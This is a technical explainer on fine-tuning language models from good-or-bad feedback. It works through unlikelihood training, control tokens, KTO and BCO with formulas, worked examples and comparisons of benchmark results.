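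$$L = \frac{G}{2 - p}, \qquad G = \max(0,\; p_{\text{neg}} - p_{\text{ref}})$$

The fraction is the logistic function applied to $-\log(1-p)$. Its push on the logit is $G\,p(1-p)/(2-p)^2$, which fades for both very likely and very unlikely tokens, so training barely affects a comma that the model predicts confidently. The method uses no correct answers or labels. It raised the average score on seven maths benchmarks by 2.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 7.5 for the 4B model and 6.0 for the 8B model.

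This descendant of unlikelihood training does use a reference model, both for $G$ and for a separate KL penalty. When Pei and colleagues removed the KL penalty from the 4B model's training, the run collapsed at around step 120, even though the loss is bounded. A bounded loss still doesn't give the model anything to imitate. Welleck and colleagues and Mu and colleagues used a likelihood loss on good text for that, which Pei and colleagues did not have.

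It is also unclear how much of their gain comes from identifying flawed reasoning. When they replaced the instruction to reason badly with irrelevant Wikipedia articles, the 4B model's gain was still competitive.

### Control tokens

With control tokens, the developer adds a label $c$, either "good" or "bad", to each training example and trains on all of them with the ordinary likelihood loss:

$$L = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)$$

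For the four-answer prompt, suppose the training data are samples from the starting model. A and B appear equally often with the good label, so the model learns to give each a probability of 0.50 under that label. C appears seven times as often as D with the bad label, so the model learns to give them probabilities of 0.875 and 0.125 under that label. When the developer then puts the good label in the prompt, the model answers correctly every time.

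Control-token training needs no added constraint because every term is an SFT loss, which has a lower bound, and each label has its own target distribution. No term pushes a probability towards zero, so none causes squeezing.

In the example, training only sorts the model's existing outputs by label and leaves its overall behaviour unchanged. The samples are 60% good and 40% bad, and mixing the two learned distributions in those proportions gives back the original probabilities of 0.30, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.05. Training on data from another source would change the model's overall behaviour, and the model could forget other abilities, as in ordinary SFT.

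In the example, training on bad outputs as well gives the same result under the good label as rejection fine-tuning. If each label had its own free logits, the bad outputs would have no effect on the good label. In a real network the labels share parameters, so the model can learn vocabulary and facts from bad text, as well as which features distinguish good outputs from bad ones. But it also becomes better at producing bad outputs when the prompt contains the bad label.

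*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used this idea to make GPT-2 less toxic. The method scores samples from the model, sorts them into five equal groups by score and gives each group its own token. The model learns to imitate each group when given that group's token, then generates new samples using the best group's token, and the cycle repeats. The share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52.0% to 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The same automatic scorer supplied the training scores and the test results, which favours any method that optimises for it. Human raters found Quark's outputs less toxic than GPT-2's but no different from PPO's.

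Quark uses a reference model, because Lu and colleagues added a KL penalty to keep the model close to the original GPT-2 through repeated rounds of training on its own samples. The likelihood loss would have a lower bound even without this penalty.

### Control tokens compared with unlikelihood training

Korbak, Shi and colleagues compared the two techniques directly in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), without a reference model for either. They mostly trained from scratch, using models of 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of text, so their results are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning large models. An automatic scorer marked each sentence or line of code as good or bad. The three aims were to avoid toxic language, avoid revealing personal information and follow Python's style guide.

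Control tokens gave the most consistent results. The average toxicity score of the model's text was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained the ordinary way. The model trained with control tokens was also slightly better at predicting the last word of a passage, but worse at writing working code.

Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity a lot but had only a small effect on personal information and code style. Korbak and colleagues also had another language model search for prompts that would provoke bad outputs. Against these prompts, unlikelihood training gave the most robust model on toxicity and the least robust on personal information. The model trained to avoid toxicity had very low accuracy on the last-word test, and unlikelihood training consistently gave the lowest code-writing scores.

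The differences between tasks may come from what makes a sentence bad. A toxic sentence often contains words that are bad almost anywhere, and a token-level penalty can suppress those words. A sentence that reveals an address is made of names, numbers and common words that the model should still produce in other contexts. Korbak and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They also trained models on the good text alone, repeating it to keep the token count the same. This beat control tokens on code style, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks, as measured by KL divergence from a much stronger model. That supports keeping bad text in the training data and labeling it. When they introduced control tokens only for the second half of training, the score for personal information was 0.0018, compared with 0.0013 when they used control tokens throughout.

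Later work still puts the labels into pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes inserting a warning tag at random positions in unsafe passages. During generation, the decoding procedure avoids continuations likely to lead to the tag, so the developer steers with the bad label instead of the good one. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) argues that a model trained only on filtered text can't handle unsafe inputs.

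Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a benefit from bad text even without labels. They trained one-billion-parameter models on different proportions of toxic text. More toxic text made the base model more toxic, but it also made toxicity easier to separate from other concepts inside the network. After they adjusted the models' internal activity to suppress toxicity, the models trained on toxic text balanced low toxicity and general ability better than those trained without it.

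For fine-tuning, the results are less favourable to control tokens. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared them with DPO and a simplified form of PPO on models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, using GPT-4 to judge the replies. The differences were statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above, where control tokens did worse. The simplified PPO used only a +1 or −1 for each output, which is no more information than control tokens give. Unlike control-token training, it compared the policy with a frozen reference model, and it matched DPO at every size except 30 billion.

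## KTO: learning from outputs labelled good or bad

The simplified PPO's results suggested to Ethayarajh and colleagues that good-or-bad labels might be enough if the loss had the right shape. They took the shape from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain gains and losses, and called their method Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO).

### From gambles to outputs

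In prospect theory, people judge an outcome $z$ by its distance from a reference point $z_0$, such as the money they already have. Tversky and Kahneman fitted this value function to people's choices between gambles:

$$v(z) = \begin{cases} (z - z_0)^{\alpha} & \text{if } z \geq z_0 \\ -\lambda\,(z_0 - z)^{\alpha} & \text{if } z < z_0 \end{cases}$$

The median values were $\alpha = 0.88$ and $\lambda = 2.25$. With these numbers, winning $100 has a value of 58 and losing $100 has a value of −129, so a typical person turns down an even bet between the two, a pattern called loss aversion. Winning $200 has a value of 106, less than twice the value of winning $100, because sensitivity falls with distance from the reference point.

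KTO applies the same idea to a model's outputs. The outcome is the implied reward $r_\theta(x,y)$, and the reference point is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. This divergence equals the average implied reward of the policy's own outputs, so an output counts as a gain only if training has raised its probability more than it has raised that of the policy's typical output.

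The power curve caused numerical problems in training (its slope is infinite at the reference point, where training begins). Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with the logistic function $\sigma$, which also flattens with distance on both sides. In place of $\lambda$ they used two weights, $\lambda_D$ for desirable outputs and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones. The value of an output is then

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

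and the loss is the average shortfall from the highest possible value:

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

Here $\lambda_y$ is the weight for the example's label, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the curve flattens. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every implied reward and $z_0$ are zero, and an example with weight 1 has a loss of 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on a desirable output falls to 0.27 when its reward is 10 nats above $z_0$ and rises to 0.73 when it is 10 nats below. For an undesirable output the two numbers swap. The loss on one example stays between 0 and its weight, so KTO avoids the danger of $L^{-}$, which can fall without limit.

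### Estimating the reference point

Computing $z_0$ exactly would require sampling many outputs from the policy at every step, which is slow. KTO instead reuses the training batch. It shifts the outputs by one place, so that the first prompt goes with the second output, the second prompt with the third, and the last prompt with the first. Then it averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs over the $m$ examples and replaces a negative average with zero:

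$$\hat{z}_0 = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x_i)}\right), \qquad j = (i \bmod m) + 1$$

If three mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 2.0, −0.5 and 0.9, the estimate is their average, 0.8, and all three examples in the batch share it. The matched outputs would be a poor basis for the estimate because annotators picked them as clearly good or clearly bad, so their rewards are unusually large.

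Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased. The mismatched outputs are not samples from the policy, which would not answer a question about tax law with a recipe. The average captures changes in probability that have little to do with the prompt. If training makes all assistant-like text more probable, the mismatched pairs also become more probable, and $\hat{z}_0$ rises.

KTO does not backpropagate through $z_0$, and Ethayarajh and colleagues give stability as the reason. The formula shows one problem that a gradient through $z_0$ could cause. The loss on an undesirable output falls when $z_0$ rises, so the gradient would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model in any direction.

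Treating $z_0$ as a constant also means that it only affects the strength of the gradient on a desirable output, which always points towards making that output more likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe $z_0$ as forcing the model to learn what makes an output good, since a blunt increase in probability also raises $z_0$ and brings no progress. In the example with four possible answers, a model that always gives A has an implied reward for A and an exact $z_0$ that both equal 1.20, so its loss on A is back at the starting value of 0.5, but the next step would still push towards A at full strength.

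A developer can set $z_0$ to zero if the reference model has already gone through SFT on the same outputs that KTO uses as desirable examples, because the estimate then soon approaches zero. Dropping it saves a forward pass. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider the estimate necessary if the model has had no SFT or was trained on other data. Hugging Face offers a related loss with no KL term, and recommends it when the desirable outputs are better than what the model writes by default. For ordinary KTO, Hugging Face recommends at least four examples per device at each step, because a small batch gives a poor estimate of $z_0$ no matter how many batches the developer accumulates before updating the model.

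### How strongly each example counts

Differentiating the loss gives the gradient for one example:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mp\, \lambda_y\, \beta\, \sigma(\beta d)\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta d)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad d = r_\theta(x,y) - z_0$$

The sign is minus for desirable outputs and plus for undesirable ones. This is the gradient of the plain losses $L^{+}$ and $L^{-}$ multiplied by a weight that depends on $d$. The table gives that weight for a desirable output with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda_D = 1$. The last column shows what the weight would be if the loss used the logarithm of the logistic function, as DPO does.

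| Reward relative to z0, in nats | KTO | With the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| −60 | 0.0002 | 0.0998 |
| −30 | 0.0045 | 0.0953 |
| 0 | 0.0250 | 0.0500 |
| +30 | 0.0045 | 0.0047 |
| +60 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

Both losses stop raising the probability of a desirable output once the model has learned it. The logarithmic loss gives the most weight to outputs that the model is failing to learn, while KTO gives them almost none. A drop of 30 nats over a 200-token answer is only 0.15 nats per token, so each token has become about 14% less likely on average.

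Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as an advantage because real feedback is noisy. If an output labelled "good" keeps becoming less likely during training, the label may be wrong, and KTO hardly trains on it. But correct examples that are difficult to learn, such as a rare type of proof or good behaviour that conflicts with most of the data, can drop out of training in the same way. To counter this, they suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes over the data. With $\beta = 0.01$, the weight at 30 nats is still 98% of its maximum, compared with 18% at $\beta = 0.1$.

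KTO's protection against wrong labels is also limited. Every example starts at $d = 0$, where its weight is highest, and loses weight only if the rest of the data pushes it tens of nats in the direction opposite to its label. A toxic reply labelled "good" therefore has full weight from the first step, and the model learns it if nothing else in the dataset counteracts it.

The same arithmetic applies to squeezing. In the four-answer example, cutting D from 0.05 to 0.0005 lowers its reward by 4.6 nats, which leaves the weight at about 95% of its maximum if $z_0$ stays near zero. KTO therefore offers little protection against repeated steps on a short, rare mistake, beyond what the good examples provide. It handles ordinary tokens better than unlikelihood training does. When the examples have equal weight, a comma that is equally common in good and bad outputs is pushed up as much as down, so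 its probability does not change.

KTO and DPO also differ in how they handle contradictory feedback. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer reply $a$ to reply $b$, the rest prefer $b$, and $\beta = 0.1$. The best policy under DPO multiplies the reference model's odds of $a$ against $b$ by $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model favours $b$ by more than that, $b$ stays more likely even after DPO has finished. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a KTO step always raises the odds of the majority's choice when $\lambda_D = \lambda_U$. They count this as better worst-case behaviour, though DPO also raises those odds at first and then stops at a fixed point. KTO has no such stopping point, so the minority's preference has no lasting influence on the result. They note in their impact statement that this conflicts with many theories of fairness.

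### Weights and other settings

Real feedback rarely contains equal numbers of good and bad labels. With $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable outputs, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that satisfy

$$1 \;\leq\; \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \;\leq\; \frac{3}{2}$$

With one good output for every ten bad ones, $\lambda_U = 1$ and $\lambda_D$ is between 10 and 15. The range comes from experiments. A ratio of 4:3 worked best on imbalanced samples from three datasets of human feedback, and 1:1 worked best on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-written ratings. Hugging Face recommends a ratio between 1:1 and 4:3.

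These recommended ratios give the good outputs at least as much total weight as the bad ones, which is the reverse of loss aversion, the best-known finding of prospect theory. KTO does keep the theory's reference point and flattening curve. Ethayarajh and colleagues suppose that most benchmarks reward producing good outputs more than avoiding bad ones. They suggest that a ratio below 1 may work better for tasks such as preventing toxic text.

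Performance depends most on the learning rate. Ethayarajh and colleagues put the best rate for KTO at 2 to 10 times the best rate for DPO, and recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶ for models of about 8 billion parameters. If the rate is too high, the desirable outputs become less likely along with the undesirable ones. Hugging Face recommends a lower rate, typically no more than 10⁻⁶ at $\beta = 0.1$. That is the usual value of $\beta$. Lower values suit a model already fine-tuned on the same data, and values up to 0.5 suit a model that is already strong.

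### The 2024 comparisons with DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues first compared KTO with DPO on the same Pythia models (up to 12 billion parameters) and Llama models (7, 13 and 30 billion) that they had used to test control tokens. The training data combined human preferences from Anthropic's HH, OpenAssistant and SHP, which comes from Reddit. GPT-4 judged each model's replies against the replies that SFT would have used as targets.

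After an initial SFT stage, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without that stage, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. On the Pythia models, the difference was not significant. Without SFT, DPO made replies much longer, and the models tended to ramble and invent whole conversations. KTO kept reply length roughly constant. The 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO. All methods used DPO's default learning rate, which is too low for KTO according to later advice.

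Every label in this experiment came from splitting a preference pair, so KTO might have benefited from having both outputs of each pair in its data. In the first of two further experiments testing this, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable outputs before training Llama-7B. At 90%, one good output remained for every ten bad ones, so most bad outputs no longer had a matching good one. With $\lambda_D$ raised to 13.33, KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the complete pairs.

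In the second, they trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant and kept only one output per prompt, which removed 72% of the training data.

| Model | Win rate against the SFT targets, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.525 |
| DPO | 0.600 |
| KTO, all outputs | 0.652 |
| KTO, one output per prompt | 0.631 |
| Official instruction-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.621 |

The 90% confidence intervals are about 0.036 on either side, so the difference between 0.631 and 0.600 could be chance. The result is better evidence that KTO can work without pairs than that it beats DPO. Human judges found a larger, significant gap. In 214 comparisons per model, they preferred the full KTO model's replies to the SFT targets 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's replies 62.1% of the time.

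The main limitation of both experiments is that the labels came from annotators who had compared two replies side by side. Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down each apply their own standard, and many never click. Good labels may also be concentrated on easy prompts and bad ones on hard prompts, whereas a dataset made by splitting pairs has one of each for every prompt. The experiments show that KTO can learn from split pairs, but they don't establish how well it learns from feedback that was never paired.

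### Which parts of the loss matter

To test the parts of the loss, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, for one pass over UltraFeedback. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K (school maths problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, varied reasoning tasks).

| Training after SFT | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
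| KTO, standard | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one output per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO, no z0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, no reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 |
| KTO, logarithm of the logistic function | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, linear value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |

Making the value function linear causes the largest drop on BBH, to 6.1% accuracy. A linear value function does not saturate, so the loss becomes a multiple of $L^{+}$ plus a multiple of the unbounded $L^{-}$. The model still scores slightly above the SFT model on GSM8K, so an unbounded penalty can cause severe damage that does not show up on every benchmark.

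Replacing the logistic function with its logarithm, which gives the most weight to outputs the model is failing to learn, removes nearly all of KTO's lead over DPO. On this dataset, the lead therefore seems to come mainly from the low weight on such outputs. That fits the explanation about wrong labels, because UltraFeedback's ratings are noisy, but nobody checked which examples lost their weight or whether their labels were wrong.

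Changing the weights also affected scores. Halving $\lambda_D$ cut BBH from 52.6% to 30.5%, and doubling it cut GSM8K to 43.0%. Even $\lambda_D = 1.33$, which is within the recommended range, lowered BBH to 45.4%. On TydiQA, a test of question answering in many languages, KTO scored 31.2, below the SFT model's 36.3 and DPO's 36.5.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also ran KTO on good outputs alone. With $\beta = 0.01$, it averaged 29.6 over six benchmarks, almost the same as SFT on the same data (29.7). With $\beta = 0.1$, which keeps the model closer to the reference model, it averaged 31.1.

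### KTO without a reference model

A frozen reference model takes up memory, so Ethayarajh and colleagues tried leaving it out. Their variant assumes that the reference model gives every possible output the same probability, whatever the prompt. If there are $N$ possible outputs, the implied reward becomes $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \log N$ and the KL divergence becomes $\log N - H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the policy. Subtracting one from the other removes $N$:

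$$r_\theta(x,y) - z_0 = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

(Ethayarajh and colleagues print a minus sign before the entropy, which appears to be a slip.) Since $-H$ is the average log-likelihood of the policy's outputs, a desirable output now counts as a gain if it is more likely than the policy's typical output.

The assumption is false, because any language model assigns a fluent sentence a far higher probability than a random string. In practice, it changes how much weight each example gets. With a real reference model, every example starts with a reward of zero and full weight. Without one, an output's starting reward and weight depend on how predictable and how long it is. Suppose a good human-written answer has a log-likelihood of −150 and the policy's typical answer has −60. At $\beta = 0.1$, the difference of 90 nats makes the starting weight about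 two thousand times smaller than the maximum, so the model would barely learn from the answer.

Even so, the variant scored only 1.0 point lower on BBH and 6.0 points lower on GSM8K than standard KTO, and it did better than DPO on both. It was harder to tune, since changing $\lambda_D$ from the reported 1.75 to 1.5 or 2.0 lowered scores by several points. The good and bad outputs in UltraFeedback all came from language models, which probably kept most of them within the range where the weights are useful, so human-written answers would be a harder test.

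### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons on newer models are less favourable to KTO. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models on GSM8K, using the same codebase for all methods. The preference data were pairs of the models' own answers, and SFT used GSM8K's reference solutions. SimPO is a paired method that needs no reference model.

| Model size | Before training | SFT | DPO | KTO | SimPO |
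|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.56 | 33.97 | 33.97 | 33.81 | 26.08 |
| 1.5B | 31.16 | 54.36 | 49.08 | 51.15 | 38.67 |
| 7B | 75.82 | 76.42 | 83.85 | 80.21 | 85.82 |

KTO scored below SFT at 1.5 billion parameters and below both paired methods at 7 billion. In a larger test at 1.5 billion, with five runs per method, KTO scored 50.48% and DPO 49.76%, a difference well within the noise. These tests did not reproduce the 13.5-point lead on GSM8K that Ethayarajh and colleagues found for KTO with Zephyr.

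Two details weaken the result at 7 billion parameters. Li used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for every method, although KTO's designers recommend 5 × 10⁻⁶. The scoring also required a fixed answer format, and Li found that formatting differences explain part of the ranking at that size. On MATH, a harder benchmark, the five methods tested at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 points of each other.

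*Step-KTO* (2025) reports a comparison of plain KTO with other methods, including a variant of KTO that also labels the individual steps of a solution. After one round of training from an 8-billion-parameter model, plain KTO scored 56.2% on the MATH-500 benchmark. IRPO, a paired method for reasoning, scored 58.2%, SimPO 55.8% and IPO 52.6%. The variant with step labels scored 59.4%. Plain KTO solved ten fewer of the 500 problems than IRPO.

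KTO loses most clearly on safety. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, trained LLaMA-7B on a mixture of ordinary instructions and safety data, then measured how often it answered harmful requests. The table gives the rates in percent at low sampling temperature.

| Source of the harmful requests | SFT model before this training | DPO | PPO | KTO |
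|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the training data | 17.4 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| BeaverTails | 57.9 | 12.6 | 18.0 | 31.2 |
| DataAdvisor | 91.4 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 37.1 |

On requests like those in training, KTO performed nearly as well as DPO. But on DataAdvisor, which has requests from another source, the KTO model answered about 14 times as many harmful requests as the DPO model. KTO did well on factual accuracy, where it and DPO were the most robust to unfamiliar prompts.

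The settings may account for part of the safety gap. Janiak and colleagues used $\beta = 0.5$ for KTO and 0.1 for DPO. At 0.5, the gradient on a harmful reply drops below 3% of its maximum once the reply is 10 nats below $z_0$, so training on it ends early. They also list no extra weight for undesirable outputs, which Ethayarajh and colleagues propose for this kind of task. Nobody has rerun the test with a lower $\beta$ and that extra weight.

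One weakness of KTO, shared with other methods, is that it uses a fixed dataset. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), two of whom helped design KTO, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, KTO and GRPO. They trained with each method on either stored outputs from other models or fresh samples from the model being trained, and scored both with the same reward model. Win rates were 1.3 to 1.6 times as high with fresh samples.

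Liu and colleagues then made two changes that let training on stored data match training on fresh samples. Every few steps, they replaced the reference model with the previous version of the policy. They also clipped the ratio of the two models' probabilities for each token to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss. They derived the clipping from a part of prospect theory that KTO left out, people's tendency to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. Most of the gain came from updating the reference model, but the match required both changes.

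If the reference model is updated during training, the implied reward measures only the change over the last few steps. It therefore stays near zero, and KTO's curve gives an example most of its weight even after the model has learned it. Updating also removes the anchor to the starting model, and Liu and colleagues report that more frequent updates make training less stable. It does not make up for poor data either. In a test with DPO, the quarter of the stored outputs that the starting model rated least likely gave much worse results than the rest.

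### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts from fully masked text and fills in many positions in parallel, over several rounds, instead of writing from left to right. The probability of an output is therefore not a simple product over tokens, and computing it exactly is infeasible. KTO needs that probability to compute both the implied reward and the reference point.

In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) replace the log-likelihood with an estimate called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). To compute it, they mask $l$ of the output's $L$ tokens at random, add up the model's log-probabilities for the masked tokens, and multiply the sum by $L/l$. They average this over several random maskings. The implied reward becomes the policy's ELBO minus the reference model's. Each ELBO is a lower bound on a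 log-likelihood, but their difference can be above or below the true log-ratio.

Jindal and colleagues use the batch's average implied reward as the reference point, with each output matched to its own prompt. This requires no extra computation, and they prove that it minimises the noise from the random maskings among all baselines that are constant across a batch. However, the average depends on outputs chosen for being good or bad, which Ethayarajh and colleagues had avoided. In a balanced batch, the two kinds roughly offset each other. If most of the batch is bad, the average falls as training makes those outputs less likely, and an undesirable output's implied reward must fall further before its effect on training fades.

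They trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open diffusion model, on two datasets, both again consisting of preference pairs split into single outputs. GPT-4o mini then compared the trained models' replies with those of the original. The trained models won 65.9% of comparisons on kto-mix-14k and 62.3% on UltraFeedback. Without the batch average, the win rate on kto-mix-14k was 60.6%. Training on UltraFeedback raised the GSM8K score from 79.5% to 82.8% and changed scores on four other benchmarks by less than one point. LLaDA-1.5, trained on about 350,000 preference pairs, won 57.2% and 60.3% on the same two test sets. That comparison favours KTO, because only the KTO models had trained on data from the same source as the test prompts.

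In slides for a 2026 workshop, Jindal and colleagues report that the win rate rose with the number of random maskings per output, from 57.0% with two to 62.5% with four and 65.9% with eight. Using different random maskings for the policy and the reference model lowered the last figure to 61.1%, because the noise in the two estimates no longer cancelled. The diffusion version also reproduced the asymmetry behind KTO's weighting rule. Removing good outputs from the training data lowered the win rate far more than removing bad ones, even after Jindal and colleagues had adjusted the weights to compensate.

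## Binary classifier optimisation and feedback from users

KTO took its loss from a theory of how people value gains and losses. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, started from a more familiar task, which is training a classifier to tell thumbs-up outputs from thumbs-down ones. Their method, BCO, has no separate classifier network, because the classifier's score for an output is its implied reward. With $\mathcal{D}^{+}$ for the good outputs and $\mathcal{D}^{-}$ for the bad ones, the loss is

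$$L_{\text{BCO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^{+}}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\,(r_\theta - \delta))\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^{-}}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\,(\delta - r_\theta))\big]$$

The classifier's threshold $\delta$ is a level of implied reward, like KTO's $z_0$. When $\delta = 0$, the loss is ordinary binary cross-entropy.

### Why the loss bounds DPO's from above

Suppose for a moment that the good and bad outputs do come in pairs. For one pair, let $u = \beta\,(r_\theta(y^{+}) - \delta)$ and $v = \beta\,(\delta - r_\theta(y^{-}))$. The threshold cancels when the two are added, so $u + v$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the implied rewards, which is all that DPO's loss depends on. Since $-\log\sigma(u) = \log(1 + e^{-u})$, BCO's loss on the pair is

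$$\log\big[(1+e^{-u})(1+e^{-v})\big] = \log\big(1 + e^{-(u+v)} + e^{-u} + e^{-v}\big)$$

DPO's loss on the same pair is $\log(1 + e^{-(u+v)})$. BCO's loss has an additional error term, $e^{-u} + e^{-v}$, inside the logarithm. This term is always positive, so BCO's loss is larger than DPO's whatever the threshold, and making BCO's loss small also makes DPO's loss small.

The threshold $\delta$ affects how tight the bound is. Changing $\delta$ changes $u$ and $v$ but not their sum, and the error term is smallest when the two are equal, which happens when $\delta$ is halfway between the two implied rewards. For example, suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has made both outputs in a pair less likely, the good one by 10 nats and the bad one by 30. DPO's loss is then 0.13, while BCO's is 1.36 with $\delta = 0$ and 0.63 with $\delta = -20$.

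Unpaired outputs have no partner to define a midpoint, so Jung and colleagues use the midpoint between the average rewards of the good and the bad outputs, smoothed over recent batches:

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^{+}}[r_\theta] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^{-}}[r_\theta]\Big)$$

Minimising an upper bound does not always minimise the quantity it bounds, as the BCO paper concedes. Without paired data, BCO's loss also bounds a different quantity, the average DPO-style loss over every combination of one good output and one bad one. This includes combinations that answer different prompts, which DPO would never compare.

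### The threshold and KTO's reference point in one batch

An invented batch of four outputs shows how $\delta$ differs from $z_0$. Training has made all four less likely, as often happens, but has lowered the likelihood of the good ones less. The average reward is −10 for the good outputs and −30 for the bad ones, so $\delta = -20$. Suppose KTO's average over mismatched pairs is −10, which clipping at zero raises to $z_0 = 0$. The weights below show how strongly each output's log-likelihood is pushed, with $\beta = 0.1$ and KTO's $\lambda$ weights at 1.

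| Output | Implied reward | Distance from δ | BCO weight | Distance from z0 | KTO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 | −5 | +15 | 0.018 | −5 | 0.024 |
| Good 2 | −15 | +5 | 0.038 | −15 | 0.015 |
| Bad 1 | −25 | −5 | 0.038 | −25 | 0.007 |
| Bad 2 | −35 | −15 | 0.018 | −35 | 0.003 |

BCO puts all four outputs on the correct side of its threshold and concentrates on the two nearest to it. KTO treats both good outputs as losses and both bad ones as already dealt with. In total, it pushes almost four times as hard on the good outputs as on the bad ones, so it mostly pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

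Jung and colleagues consider the clipping at zero a flaw. In their run with Llama-3.1-8B on a dataset called Capybara, $z_0$ fell to zero early and stayed there. They argue that the average implied reward over the reference model's own outputs must fall if the policy moves at all, because it equals minus the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy. KTO's designers intended the average over the policy's outputs, which can never be negative. Both statements are true. After the single step against C in the four-answer example, the average implied reward is −0.09 over the starting model's answers and +0.08 over the new model's. A fixed dataset usually resembles the starting model's answers more than the new model's, so the criticism has some force in practice.

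BCO's threshold $\delta$ follows the rewards, so if every implied reward falls by another 20 nats, $\delta$ also falls by 20 and the loss stays the same. Like DPO, BCO can therefore fail to penalise the model when good outputs become less likely. In the experiments, BCO and DPO led to similar and relatively large KL divergences from the reference model, while KTO and BCO with $\delta = 0$ stayed much closer to it.

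### When good and bad labels come from different prompts

Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer* describes a deployed model that writes well but codes badly. Most of its thumbs-up outputs therefore answer writing prompts, and most of its thumbs-down outputs answer coding prompts. A classifier can separate the two groups by recognising code, without learning what makes code good. The policy would then lower the loss by making the kind of code in the data less likely. Since its probabilities for a coding prompt must add up to one, the probability it takes from that code would go to outputs that nobody has labelled.

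The correction in the library, underlying distribution matching, uses a second classifier that takes only the prompt as input. An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, and the classifier estimates the probability $q$ that the prompt came from the good set. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of prompts from each set, the ratio $q/(1-q)$ estimates how much more common such a prompt is among the good outputs than among the bad ones. Multiplying each bad output's loss by this ratio reweights the bad set to match the good set's mix of prompts.

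Suppose that writing makes up 80% of the good pile and 20% of the bad pile, and coding makes up the rest. The ratio is then 4 for writing and 0.25 for coding. By default, Hugging Face keeps the ratio between 0.5 and 10 to stop a few examples from dominating, so coding gets 0.5. After weighting, writing makes up two-thirds of the bad pile, which is closer to the 80% in the good pile but still below it. The correction also halves the weight of the coding failures, even though coding is where the model most needs to improve.

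### How BCO compares with KTO and DPO

Jung and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets of preference pairs, which they split into single outputs for BCO and KTO. GPT-4o judged the models' outputs against the preferred replies. KTO generally did worse than DPO, and so did BCO with $\delta = 0$. With the threshold, BCO matched DPO in most settings. In the KTO ablation, by contrast, using the logarithm of the logistic function removed nearly all of KTO's lead. BCO uses that logarithm too, so its threshold seems to offset any loss in performance from the logarithm, at least on these data.

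Longer replies may explain some of the gain. On Capybara, the smaller Llama model wrote replies averaging 417 tokens after BCO, 387 after DPO, 323 after KTO and 324 after BCO without the threshold. Win rates roughly rose with reply length. The judge had instructions to ignore length, but such instructions don't always work.

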